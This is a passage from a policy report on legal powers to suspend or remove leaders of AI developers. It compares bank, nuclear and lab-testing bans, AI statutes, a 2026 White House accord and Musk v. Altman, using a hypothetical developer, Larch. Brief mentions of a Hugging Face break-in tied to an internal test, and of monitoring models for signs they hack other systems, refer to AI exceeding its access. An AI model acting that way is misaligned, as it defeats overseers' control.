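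Geisen maintained that he had believed what he told the Commission. In 2009 a licensing board set the order aside by two votes to one, because the Commission's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. A federal jury had convicted him over the same affair in 2007. The board and the jury therefore reached different conclusions about what he had known, after years of investigation and with access to the company's records.

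An AI developer's staff could easily end up in Geisen's position. People who write safety reports for a regulator often rely on tests that others ran, and a false statement may pass through several people before it reaches the report. A rule that punishes only deliberate misconduct protects the honest author, but it also protects a manager who takes care not to ask, unless the regulator can show that the manager knew. The Commission issues few such orders, and they fall more often on people close to the work than on chief executives.

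### Medical testing: Theranos and the two-year ban

American laboratories that test samples from patients need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency, inspects them and can revoke the certificate. If it does, anyone who owned or operated the laboratory may not own or operate another for two years. The agency has to prove that the laboratory broke the rules, but not that a particular owner knew or was careless.

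The best-known case is Theranos, a company that said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood. In late 2015 inspectors found faults at its laboratory in Newark, California, and the agency judged one of them an immediate danger to patients. In July 2016 the agency announced that it was revoking the laboratory's certificate, fining the company and barring its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or operating a laboratory for two years.

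The sanction came less than a year after the inspection, much faster than in the contested banking cases. The agency did not have to establish what Holmes had known, which a criminal court did not decide until 2022. Theranos appealed but closed its laboratories in October 2016. In a settlement the following April, the agency withdrew the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and the company agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years.

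A ban on running one kind of facility can leave a founder in charge of the rest of the company. The ban on Holmes covered laboratories but not her position as chief executive of Theranos, so she kept that job and turned the company towards developing a testing device. She stepped down in June 2018, when prosecutors charged her with fraud.

Automatic bans can also punish the wrong people. Laboratories must regularly analyse standard samples to prove their accuracy, and the law forbids them to send these samples elsewhere. A hospital group could lose one laboratory's certificate because a technician had forwarded a sample by mistake, and the ban would threaten every other laboratory the group owned. In 2012 Congress gave the agency discretion to impose lighter sanctions in such cases.

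### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who acts | What the regulator must show about the person | What follows | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | OCC, FDIC or Federal Reserve | Misconduct, its effect, and dishonesty or disregard for safety | Ban from all insured banks until an agency lifts it | OCC 40 orders in fiscal 2025; FDIC 36 actions in 2025; many against junior staff |
| UK finance | FCA or Prudential Regulation Authority | Not fit and proper; for discipline, a failure to take reasonable steps | Loss of approval for one role, or a ban from some or all regulated roles | Rare for heads of large banks |
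| Euro-area banking | ECB | Does not meet the requirements for the post | Loss of the post at that bank | Seldom by formal decision |
| US nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Deliberate misconduct or knowingly false information | Ban from licensed work for a set period | Few orders |
| US medical testing | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | That the person owned or operated a laboratory whose certificate it revoked | Two-year ban from owning or operating a laboratory | Follows revocation, which is uncommon |

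Suppose that Larch's safety lead signs a test report without noticing that a quarter of the results are missing, and an inspector finds the gap. An American bank regulator could probably not ban him, because one careless act shows neither dishonesty nor continuing disregard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not bar him either, because he did not know the results were missing. A British regulator could discipline him if a careful person would have checked and the company had broken a rule as a result. The ECB could ask whether he had enough experience for the post if he sat on the management body. The laboratory rule would bar him for two years, however careful he had been, if Larch lost its certificate and the law counted him as an operator. It would also bar any colleague who counted as an operator, even one who had urged him to check.

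### What AI development lacks

All five regimes depend on a licence or something like it, such as a bank's deposit insurance or a laboratory's certificate. The licence gives the regulator a reason to ask who is in charge, and it determines which employers a ban covers. A banned banker knows which employers are off limits because insured banks are on a list. No American law requires a company to hold a licence before it trains or releases a large AI model, so a ban on "running an AI developer" would need its own definition of an AI developer. If that definition depended on the size of the model or the company, a banned founder could start another company just below the threshold.

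Another gap in AI oversight is inspection staff. The OCC's 2024 report lists nearly 800 employees in the division that supervises the largest banks and nearly 1,400 in the division that supervises about 1,100 others. New FDIC examiners take three years to train. In 2026, after the FDIC had lost a fifth of its staff, its inspector general warned that the agency needed to plan to replace them. Hsu could find that Russ Anderson had obstructed an examination only because the OCC had examiners in the bank asking questions.

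Outside evaluators of AI developers, such as METR, generally depend on the access the company gives them. The public knows that OpenAI staff saw warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in largely because OpenAI investigated itself and published the dates. If a leader had hidden those warnings, no examiner would have had a routine right to look for them.

AI development has more standards of conduct than it may seem, and banking's are less settled than the phrase "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" suggests. Commenters on the 2026 rule asked the agencies to list the standards and to clarify how they apply to emerging risks and novel activities. The agencies refused to write a list and left the matter to examiners' judgement "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". Examiners can exercise that judgement because they have seen thousands of loans go wrong. Few people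 have seen a dangerous AI release go wrong, so a regulator would have much less experience to draw on in judging what a prudent developer would have done.

The nuclear rule offers a way round the missing consensus. Knowingly breaking the licence holder's own procedures counts as deliberate misconduct, so the Commission can rely on a standard that the company wrote. AI developers' safety frameworks are already documents of this kind. But a nuclear operator's licence limits how freely it can rewrite its safety commitments, whereas OpenAI can revise its framework when it chooses. If a regulator enforced developers' frameworks without controlling changes to them, each company would have a reason to promise less.

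There are also few AI developers. If a regulator oversaw ten of them and issued orders at the OCC's rate of 40 a year among 1,010 institutions, it would issue one about every two and a half years. If banking is a guide, many of those orders would concern theft. The comparison is rough because the companies and their risks differ so much. But a regulator that seldom used its power would have few precedents to show officers the limits of acceptable conduct, and little practice in telling honest misjudgement from recklessness.

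Removing an officer for dishonesty towards a regulator requires the least of this apparatus. Staley's ban survived because a tribunal could compare his letter with the facts without agreeing on how a bank should be run. The cases against Russ Anderson and Geisen were harder because hers depended on what a risk officer should have challenged and his on what an engineer knew. A law against knowingly giving false safety information could work before anyone agreed on the right way to test a model. It would still require an official whom the developer had to answer and who could check the answers against the company's records.

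## What governments and courts can do now about the head of an AI developer

Bank regulators can ban a banker, but the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union give officials no similar power over the head of an AI developer. Officials can fine the company, demand reports from it or, in Europe, take its model off the market, but the board decides whether the chief executive stays. Anyone seeking removal through a government or court would have to use a law written for another purpose, such as preventing securities fraud or supervising charities. Elon Musk tried to have a court remove Sam Altman in 2026, and lost before the court considered whether Altman deserved to be removed.

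### What the AI laws allow instead

| Law | What large developers must do | What officials can do if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
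| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | The European Commission can demand documents, test the model, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's rule on false statements resembles the nuclear rule that the Commission used against David Geisen, but it binds the company, not the engineer or executive who made the statement. Suppose Larch's chief executive said publicly that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen, knowing that tests showed otherwise. The state could sue Larch for up to $1 million. That is a trivial sum for a company the size of OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*). The judgment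 might matter more than the money, because it would give Larch's directors a proven fault to act on, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had only allegations.

The European power to restrict a model is stronger, but it applies to models companies put on the European market, not to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to regulating the choice of leaders. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. One way to meet its standard on responsibility is to have at least one executive who does not also run research or product development monitor the handling of severe risks. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, which put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, fits awkwardly with that arrangement. The company could answer that another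 executive does the monitoring. If the Commission rejected that answer, it could press OpenAI to reassign the work but could not dismiss anyone.

American lawmakers added more rules during 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions safety audits in Illinois, a California process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill still before Congress in late October. The bill covers internal risk management, "strong corporate governance" and outside evaluation. As the firm describes them, none of these measures gives officials a say in who leads a company. A governance rule might still affect leaders indirectly, for example by requiring a company to name the executive responsible for safety.

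### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor also assesses it. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

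The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company only committed to "aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

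None of the four layers or the December deadlines covers appointing, suspending or removing a leader. The companies made the promises, not their leaders, and Nvidia was still taking part in December even though Huang, who had signed for it, had resigned in November.

The board committee could still affect a chief executive's position. Its members would hear directly from an auditor, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on Altman and a few executives for information. But the company hires the auditor, and at SpaceX and Meta the man who signed the accord also controls the votes that elect the directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's own board, so OpenAI may have to decide whether that committee counts or it needs another.

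Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord created no new legal requirements. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that when Trump announced the task force in early October, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the pledge. A company that promised an auditor and never hired one would face embarrassment, and possibly a claim that it had deceived customers or investors.

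### Temporary bans in Europe and China

Article 32 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, adopted in 2022, allows a temporary ban on a chief executive. A national authority that finds a company's security inadequate can issue warnings and binding instructions. If those don't work, it sets a deadline, and if the company misses it, the authority can ask a court or other competent body to stop the chief executive from exercising managerial functions there. The ban ends when the company fixes the problem, and the executive has the right to a defence and to judicial review.

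This ban is much quicker than a banking ban. The authority does not have to prove dishonesty, and the ban applies while the danger lasts, not years after the officer has left. But its purpose is to make the company secure its own networks, so it would not apply to a chief executive who ran secure systems but released a dangerous model.

NIS2 also probably does not cover most AI developers. The ban applies only to "essential" entities, which are mostly large companies in listed sectors such as energy, banking, cloud computing and data centres. AI development is not a listed sector. Google qualifies through its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. They sell remote access to models running on shared computers, and the directive's preamble treats software sold this way as a kind of cloud computing. But the legal definition depends on customers getting access to computing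 resources, and ChatGPT customers mostly get answers. The ban does not apply to social networks, which are in a lower category, so Meta's and X's networks would not by themselves expose Zuckerberg or Musk to it.

The power is weaker still against an American developer, because the ban covers managerial functions in the regulated entity, which may be a European subsidiary. An Irish court could perhaps suspend the manager of OpenAI's Irish company while Altman went on running the group from San Francisco. Ireland was also one of many member states that missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

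Article 66 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets the authorities punish serious violations by fining the person in charge up to 1 million yuan and banning them from serving as a director, supervisor or senior manager of related companies for a set period. China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer to this law, among others, for their penalties, so the head of a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could face the ban. It applies only to mishandling personal information, so it would not cover hiding the results of a weapons test.

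Chinese authorities don't always seem to want the ban, even in a grave case. In the best-known use of the law, in July 2022, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for data violations, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. It announced no ban on either, and both kept their posts at the time. Officials may seldom need the formal power, since a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an official's request to replace a manager.

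### Securities and consumer law in the United States

In the United States, securities law is the most likely means of forcing out the head of a listed AI developer. A federal court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of any company that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if the conduct shows they are unfit. The SEC can impose the same bar in its own proceedings. SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares in 2026, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June.

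A bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company can therefore remove the chief executive of a listed company, but it mostly doesn't affect the head of a private one. In March 2018 Elizabeth Holmes agreed to a ten-year bar to settle the SEC's fraud case against her, but she could remain chief executive of Theranos because it was private. The settlement also required her to give up voting control of the company.

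A controlling figure can negotiate with a regulator, as Musk did. In September 2018 the SEC sued him over his tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and asked the court to bar him from running any public company. He settled two days later. He and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. The SEC, then chaired by Jay Clayton, who now leads the White House task force, had reason to settle. Tesla's shares had fallen sharply on news of the suit, and removing Musk would have cost the investors it was protecting money.

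For an AI developer, the difficulty would be establishing the legal ground. If Larch's chief executive told investors that a model had passed every safety test, knowing that it had failed one, the SEC would have to prove that the lie mattered to people buying the shares. The lie probably would matter if the failed test threatened a launch. A fraud case would be harder to bring over a concealed danger to the public that didn't affect revenue, although that danger might be worse.

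The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also issue orders against individuals. In 2021 it banned Scott Zuckerman, the head of the phone-monitoring company SpyFone, from the surveillance business. It issued a milder order after a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly. The chief executive, James Cory Rellas, kept his job, but he must set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data from more than 25,000 people. An order like that would suit a careless AI executive better than a ban, because the duty would still apply at the executive's next company. Both men agreed to their orders, but the head of a large AI developer could afford to fight one for years.

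### Removal by a court

Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation statute lets the Court of Chancery remove a director who has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties to the company, or who has already been found by a court, on the merits, to have breached their duty of loyalty. The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf, must apply for the removal. The court must find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company.

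The procedure is mainly useful against a director who controls the votes, since shareholders can usually remove any other director themselves. It would still be a poor safety tool, because it takes two lawsuits, harm to the public counts only if it also harms the company, and no government official can start it. It can remove someone from the board but leaves the choice of chief executive to the directors. It also would not help against Musk at SpaceX, because the company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

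Attorneys general have more direct power over charities. Under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, the state's Attorney General can ask a court to remove a director of a nonprofit for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and to bar that person from re-election for a period.

In the largest recent American example, New York's Attorney General sued the National Rifle Association in 2020 and asked the court to remove its head, Wayne LaPierre, for spending the group's money on himself. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury then found him liable, and in July the judge barred him from paid work for the association for ten years. The case led to his departure, but he ran the organisation for more than three years after it was filed.

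This power matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Altman is a director of the Foundation, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware both supervise. Neither has publicly sought to remove him, and in October 2025 they allowed the reorganisation to go ahead on terms they had negotiated. If a court removed him from the Foundation's board, he would remain chief executive and a director of OpenAI Group until other directors acted. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Altman's lawyers could dispute whether California's section 5223 applies to it. Anthropic and SpaceX are not controlled by charities, and their leaders face no comparable supervision.

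### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and fund it in its early years, sought a federal court order in Oakland to remove two of its leaders, which no official had done. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), filed on 7 April, his lawyers said they would ask the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. They argued that the two men had enriched themselves at a charity's expense and that neither was "fit to serve as a steward". The request did not mention Altman's separate seat on the for-profit's board.

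Musk also asked the court to unwind OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation and return money to the charity. He wanted the judge to have continuing authority over any future product release that touched on OpenAI's founding commitments, with penalties for contempt, which would in effect have given the judge part of the Safety and Security Committee's job.

OpenAI (2026) replied three days later that Musk was changing his case far too late, less than three weeks before trial. In January, after the judge told him to list his remedies, he had identified only one, a payment to himself of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers could point out that the January notice also mentioned "appropriate equitable relief", including an injunction. But it did not mention removing anyone, and OpenAI had prepared no evidence on the subject.

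OpenAI also argued that Musk could not seek a director's removal, because section 5223 allows only a director, a sufficient number of members or the Attorney General to do so, and he had left the board years earlier. The Attorney General had brought both of the Californian cases that Musk cited as precedents for removing a charity's directors. Musk relied instead on a broader provision that lets a plaintiff with standing ask a court to "enjoin, correct" or otherwise remedy a breach of charitable trust.

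OpenAI seems to have had the stronger argument about Altman's board seat. The position on officers is less clear because section 5223 covers only directors, although it would be odd if a former donor could have a company's chief executive removed but not a charity's director. One practical reason to limit who can sue is that competitors could otherwise donate to gain the right to seek a chief executive's removal. Musk owned a direct competitor, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The drawback of the limit is that a charity's beneficiaries must rely on an elected official who may already have approved what they object to.

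The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, never had to settle the point. Just before the trial she let Musk drop his fraud claims, so only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial that spring (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jurors were instructed on the verdict form to stop after reaching that answer, so they did not consider whether anyone had betrayed the charity (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026). The judge adopted the verdict.

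Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The respective cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm to him had come earlier. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The result weakens the case for relying on private lawsuits to discipline the head of an AI developer, because organisations often drift from their purpose gradually and an outsider may have proof only after the time limit has passed. California gives its Attorney General ten years to bring comparable charity cases, so the same delay would not necessarily prevent the state from suing.

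Musk said at once that he would appeal. A losing party normally has to wait until the whole case ends, and other parts of Musk's case, mostly antitrust claims, are still before the same judge. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not done so, and he had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. Summer reports that Musk's side had gone to the appeals court were about xAI's separate trade secrets suit.

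In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. The mediation covers the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex (2026), which appears to include the claims Musk lost in May. A settlement could end the case without any court ruling on those claims. If Musk instead appealed and won, he would have shown only that he sued in time. He would still have to prove the breach at a new trial and answer OpenAI's objection that a former donor cannot ask a court to remove Altman.

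## Suspension, hearings, published reasons and review

Altman ran OpenAI throughout Musk's lawsuit, which was reasonable because Musk had proved nothing. But if a chief executive is accused of hiding a dangerous test result, leaving them in charge while the case goes on may be unsafe, and dismissing them at once may be a mistake. Suspension lets a board or regulator take away their powers first and settle the facts afterwards.

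### How suspension differs from leave and punishment

Boards sometimes announce that an executive has gone on leave, but leave only excuses the executive from working. A chief executive on paid leave can still approve a release or sign a contract unless the board also withdraws the authority to do so, as it does in a suspension.

Punishment follows a finding of fault, and Barclays kept it separate from suspension in handling the pay of its former chief executive, Jes Staley, while the FCA pursued him over his letter about Jeffrey Epstein. In January 2022 the bank froze the shares it had promised Staley but not yet handed over. In June 2023, after the FCA decided against him, the bank used its discretion to let his long-term awards lapse, according to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). If the FCA had dropped the case, Barclays could have lifted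 the freeze.

A company that wants the power to suspend its chief executive should include it in the employment contract. These contracts often let an executive resign with severance if the board removes their duties, so unless the contract makes an exception for a short paid suspension, suspending the executive during an investigation could cost the company millions.

### Suspension in American bank law

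The section of the U.S. Code that lets regulators remove bankers also gives them two powers of suspension.

| | During a removal case | After a criminal charge |
|---|---|---|
| When the agency can use it | Once it has served notice that it intends to remove or ban the person | When prosecutors charge the person with a serious crime of dishonesty or with certain money-laundering crimes |
| What the agency must conclude | That suspension is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors' interests | That the person's staying may threaten depositors' interests or public confidence in the bank |
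| How the person can object | By asking a federal district court for a stay within ten days | By asking the agency for a hearing within 30 days |
| When it ends | When the agency drops the charges or its final order takes effect, unless a court stays it sooner | When the criminal case ends or the agency lifts it |

A suspension during a removal case takes effect as soon as the agency serves it, and the bank gets a copy. The banker then has only ten days to ask a court for a stay, which would put the suspension on hold. The court's review matters because nobody outside the agency has yet looked at the evidence.

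In a 1985 case reproduced by the legal website Law.co, FDIC examiners linked a banker to most of his bank's problem loans. The agency immediately suspended him from all banking while it sought to remove him, and he asked a court to set aside or stay the suspension.

A banker facing a criminal charge gets a hearing before the agency. The agency must hold the hearing within 30 days of the request, decide within another 60, and explain any decision against the banker. An acquittal does not stop the agency from starting an ordinary removal case on the same facts.

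### *FDIC v. Mallen*

The leading case on suspension before a hearing concerned Mallen, the president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa. A federal grand jury indicted him in December 1986 for making false statements to the FDIC and to his own bank. Six weeks later the FDIC suspended him without hearing his side, and served the order on 26 January 1987. On 30 January he asked for an immediate hearing at which he could call witnesses, and the agency set one for 18 February. He sued before that date, and on 17 February a federal judge blocked the suspension because the law did not guarantee a fast enough decision or a right to present live testimony.

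In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988), Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, which reversed the lower court. The Court accepted that Mallen's job was a form of property, which the government could not take from him arbitrarily. But the government may act before giving the person a hearing if it has an important reason to act quickly and substantial assurance that its action is not baseless. The Court found that protecting depositors and public confidence was an important enough reason. The grand jury had provided the assurance by finding probable cause, which would have justified arresting Mallen.

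The Court also accepted the longest delay the law allowed, 90 days from the request for a hearing to the decision. It reasoned that a suspended officer has an interest in an unhurried decision too, because an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place. It added that the suspension did little further harm to a reputation the indictment had already damaged. The Court held that not every hearing has to include witnesses, and noted that Mallen had sued before the hearing officer could rule on his request to call them.

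The Court distinguished an earlier case about a horse trainer whom state officials had suspended for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The officials could suspend him before a hearing, but they owed him a very prompt one afterwards. Without one, he would probably have served the whole penalty before they had to prove anything. Mallen's suspension had no fixed length to serve out. The trainer's problem can also arise with longer penalties. David Geisen, the nuclear engineer, had spent more than three years under a five-year ban when a licensing board set it aside.

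Bankers have a right to a hearing because of an earlier lawsuit. In 1966, Congress created the power to suspend bankers after an indictment but did not provide for a hearing. An Illinois bank president whom the FDIC suspended in 1974 persuaded a court that the lack of a hearing was unconstitutional, and Congress added one in 1978.

The facts of *Mallen* only partly fit the Court's reasoning. The FDIC took six weeks to act, which is odd if depositors needed urgent protection. The agency had also held long hearings in September and October 1986 on whether to remove Mallen for misconduct, but the presiding judge withdrew before deciding. The FDIC needed the indictment partly because its ordinary procedure had failed. Mallen was later convicted, and Iowa's banking superintendent put his bank into receivership.

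### Weighing the interests

The Court drew its approach from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped before giving him a full hearing. Under that decision, judges must weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. In *Mathews*, the Court concluded that the government could stop the benefits before a full hearing, partly because the decision to stop them rested mostly on medical records.

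These constitutional duties bind governments. An American regulator with the power to suspend the head of an AI developer would have to provide a prompt hearing, but Larch's board would not, unless the company's rules or the chief executive's contract required one.

A private board can still use the reasoning. Suppose Larch's directors receive a log suggesting that their chief executive hid a failed test, and they judge that such a log would be misleading one time in five. An engineer from another team could check it in two days and cut that risk to one in twenty. If the release is a week away, the directors lose almost nothing by checking before they suspend her. If it is tomorrow, they should halt the release tonight and check afterwards, because a halt is easier to reverse than a public accusation.

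Larch's board would have a weaker justification than the FDIC had. Without a grand jury, it would have to find its own independent confirmation. Its suspension could also do much more damage to an innocent person, because it may be the first anyone hears of the matter, whereas Mallen had already been publicly accused. Both are reasons for a board to finish well within 90 days.

### Notice, evidence and the right to reply

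An officer cannot answer a charge as vague as "not consistently candid". American bank law requires a regulator seeking to remove a banker to give notice of the facts it relies on and to set a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. A banker who does not appear counts as consenting to the removal order.

In Staley's case, the exchange of evidence went much further. The FCA sent him a warning notice in November 2022, and he replied in writing and in person before it decided against him in May 2023. After he took the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to financial regulators, the FCA obtained emails from Epstein's estate and testimony from American lawsuits. The tribunal let the FCA amend its case and Staley amend his reply. Further arguments over witnesses and document disclosure led to a separate ruling, the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct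 Authority* (2024). A board can apply the same principle with little extra work by giving the accused officer a new chance to answer whenever it relies on new material.

The case also shows the problems poor records cause. Staley argued that the FCA had asked Barclays only whether he or the bank had known of Epstein's crimes, so the letter's description of the friendship was irrelevant. The FCA had made its enquiry by telephone, and the tribunal criticised it for not keeping adequate notes of its conversations with Barclays' chairman. The judges had to reconstruct the question from people's memories several years later. An AI developer's directors would have the same trouble if they asked informally whether the biology tests had gone well, so they should put such questions in writing.

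Barclays had tried to check Staley's account. Its chairman, its general counsel and a third senior figure each spoke to him separately, but all three relied on his word. The bank also searched its records for any client relationship with Epstein. The FCA learned of the emails that contradicted Staley from JPMorgan, his former employer. At an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be test logs that the chief executive cannot edit, or results held by an outside evaluator.

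A careful board would also hire its own lawyers, because a company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive and may be a witness, as Jason Kwon could have been at OpenAI in 2023. The outside firm should take instructions from directors who have no part in the case, and ideally should have done no earlier work for management that it might want to defend.

If the chair of the board is involved, the chair should formally withdraw and the minutes should record it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors instead left out their chair, Greg Brockman, which gave him a grievance and left the board without a chair to defend its decision. The minutes should also record what the directors read, what they asked and why they rejected the alternatives, because a board that has to justify its decision a year later will have little else to rely on.

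The accused officer should see the evidence but not necessarily learn who supplied it. Staley had already paid a fine for trying to identify a whistleblower. If a test log is enough to prove the allegation, the board does not need to name the engineer who sent it. If the case depends on one person's word, fairness is a reason to name the witness, because the officer may have good grounds for saying that the witness bears a grudge.

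The board also needs someone ready to take over. Under bank law, if indictments lead regulators to suspend every director of a national bank, the Comptroller appoints temporary ones. No official would do that for an AI developer, so the directors must choose an interim chief executive beforehand and make sure that person has seen the evidence and accepts the decision.

### What regulators publish

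British and American regulators both publish their reasons, but at different stages. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Staley explains that the FCA must publish whatever information about a final decision it considers appropriate, unless publication would be unfair to the person or would harm consumers or the financial system. The FCA can also publish before a decision is final. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining the FCA's Decision Notice against James Staley*, it published its decision against him on 12 October 2023, when his challenge was already under way. The announcement, reproduced in Markets Media's *FCA Decides to Fine and Ban James Staley* (2023), called the findings "provisional".

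The accused person can ask the Upper Tribunal to stop early publication, but the tribunal may refuse. In October 2025 it dismissed such applications in *Kasim Garipoglu & GKPay Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

American bank regulators have to publish their final orders every month. They can delay publication if it would seriously threaten a bank's soundness. Hearings are normally open to the public, and the agencies must keep the documents for at least six years. The duty to publish covers final orders, so an interim suspension could stay private for some time.

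Early publication warns other firms and lets outsiders judge whether the regulator is acting fairly, but it exposes people to findings that may later be overturned. Staley spent about 20 months under published findings before the tribunal confirmed them. Someone who eventually won would have spent just as long under them, and few readers remember that such findings are provisional. The American practice of waiting for the final order before publishing protects the individual better. If an AI developer's product is already in use, a regulator might reasonably disclose the danger at once and publish the allegation against the person later.

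### What a listed company must say

American securities rules require a listed company to announce that its chief executive is leaving, but not to explain why. The company reports the departure on Form 8-K, which is used for important events between regular reports. According to Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025), the requirement covers directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and a few other executives whose pay the company reports individually. It would usually not cover a safety lead.

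The company must disclose the decision within four business days, according to Landefeld, writing for the law firm Perkins Coie. It must also disclose handing an executive's duties to someone else for any material period. SpaceX or Anthropic therefore could not suspend its chief executive for a month without disclosing it. OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, could probably keep such a suspension private unless someone leaked it.

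The filing has to report the event and its date. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* explains that if a director resigns over a disagreement, a different part of the form applies and the company also has to describe the circumstances. PwC's *Section 217. Item 5.02*, a copy of SEC staff guidance, confirms that this rule covers a disagreement about how the chair and other directors handled an alleged breach of company policy, citing a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard.

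If Larch's board dismissed its chief executive for hiding a failed test, the filing could give only her name and a date. But if a director resigned in protest at how the others had handled the matter, Larch would have to tell investors what the disagreement was about. A director who thinks the public should know the reason therefore has one real way to get it disclosed, which is to resign in protest.

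### Why boards stay silent

One reason boards don't explain a removal is the risk of a defamation claim. If a board announces that its chief executive lied and cannot prove it, she can sue, and even a weak claim will cost money and produce months of testimony. Directors can lower the risk by publishing the facts without judging her character. "The paper given to directors on 3 March reported a pass, and the test log recorded a failure" is much easier to defend than "she was dishonest".

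Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, can also discourage a board from publishing its reasons. A company that publishes part of its lawyers' report may lose the right to withhold the rest from investors or customers who sue. Boards can instead ask from the start for a factual account to publish and separate legal advice to keep confidential. OpenAI published only a short summary of the WilmerHale review. A separate factual account would have let outsiders judge the directors' reasons without exposing the lawyers' advice.

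A severance agreement can also keep the reasons for a removal secret. The company pays severance, the executive gives up the right to sue, and both sides agree on a polite public statement that omits the reasons. This will appeal to a board in a hurry, and it does little harm after an ordinary commercial disagreement. But when an AI developer removes an executive over safety, secrecy may lead the next employer to put the same person in charge of an equally dangerous model. The chief executive's contract could address this in advance by allowing the board to publish its findings on any listed safety ground, because an executive will accept that term more readily when being hired than when leaving.

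Publishing the reasons also creates safety risks. Readers might learn from an account of a failed biology test which safeguard to attack. The board can withhold the technical detail and still say that a test failed, who knew and what they told the directors.

### The Staley ruling

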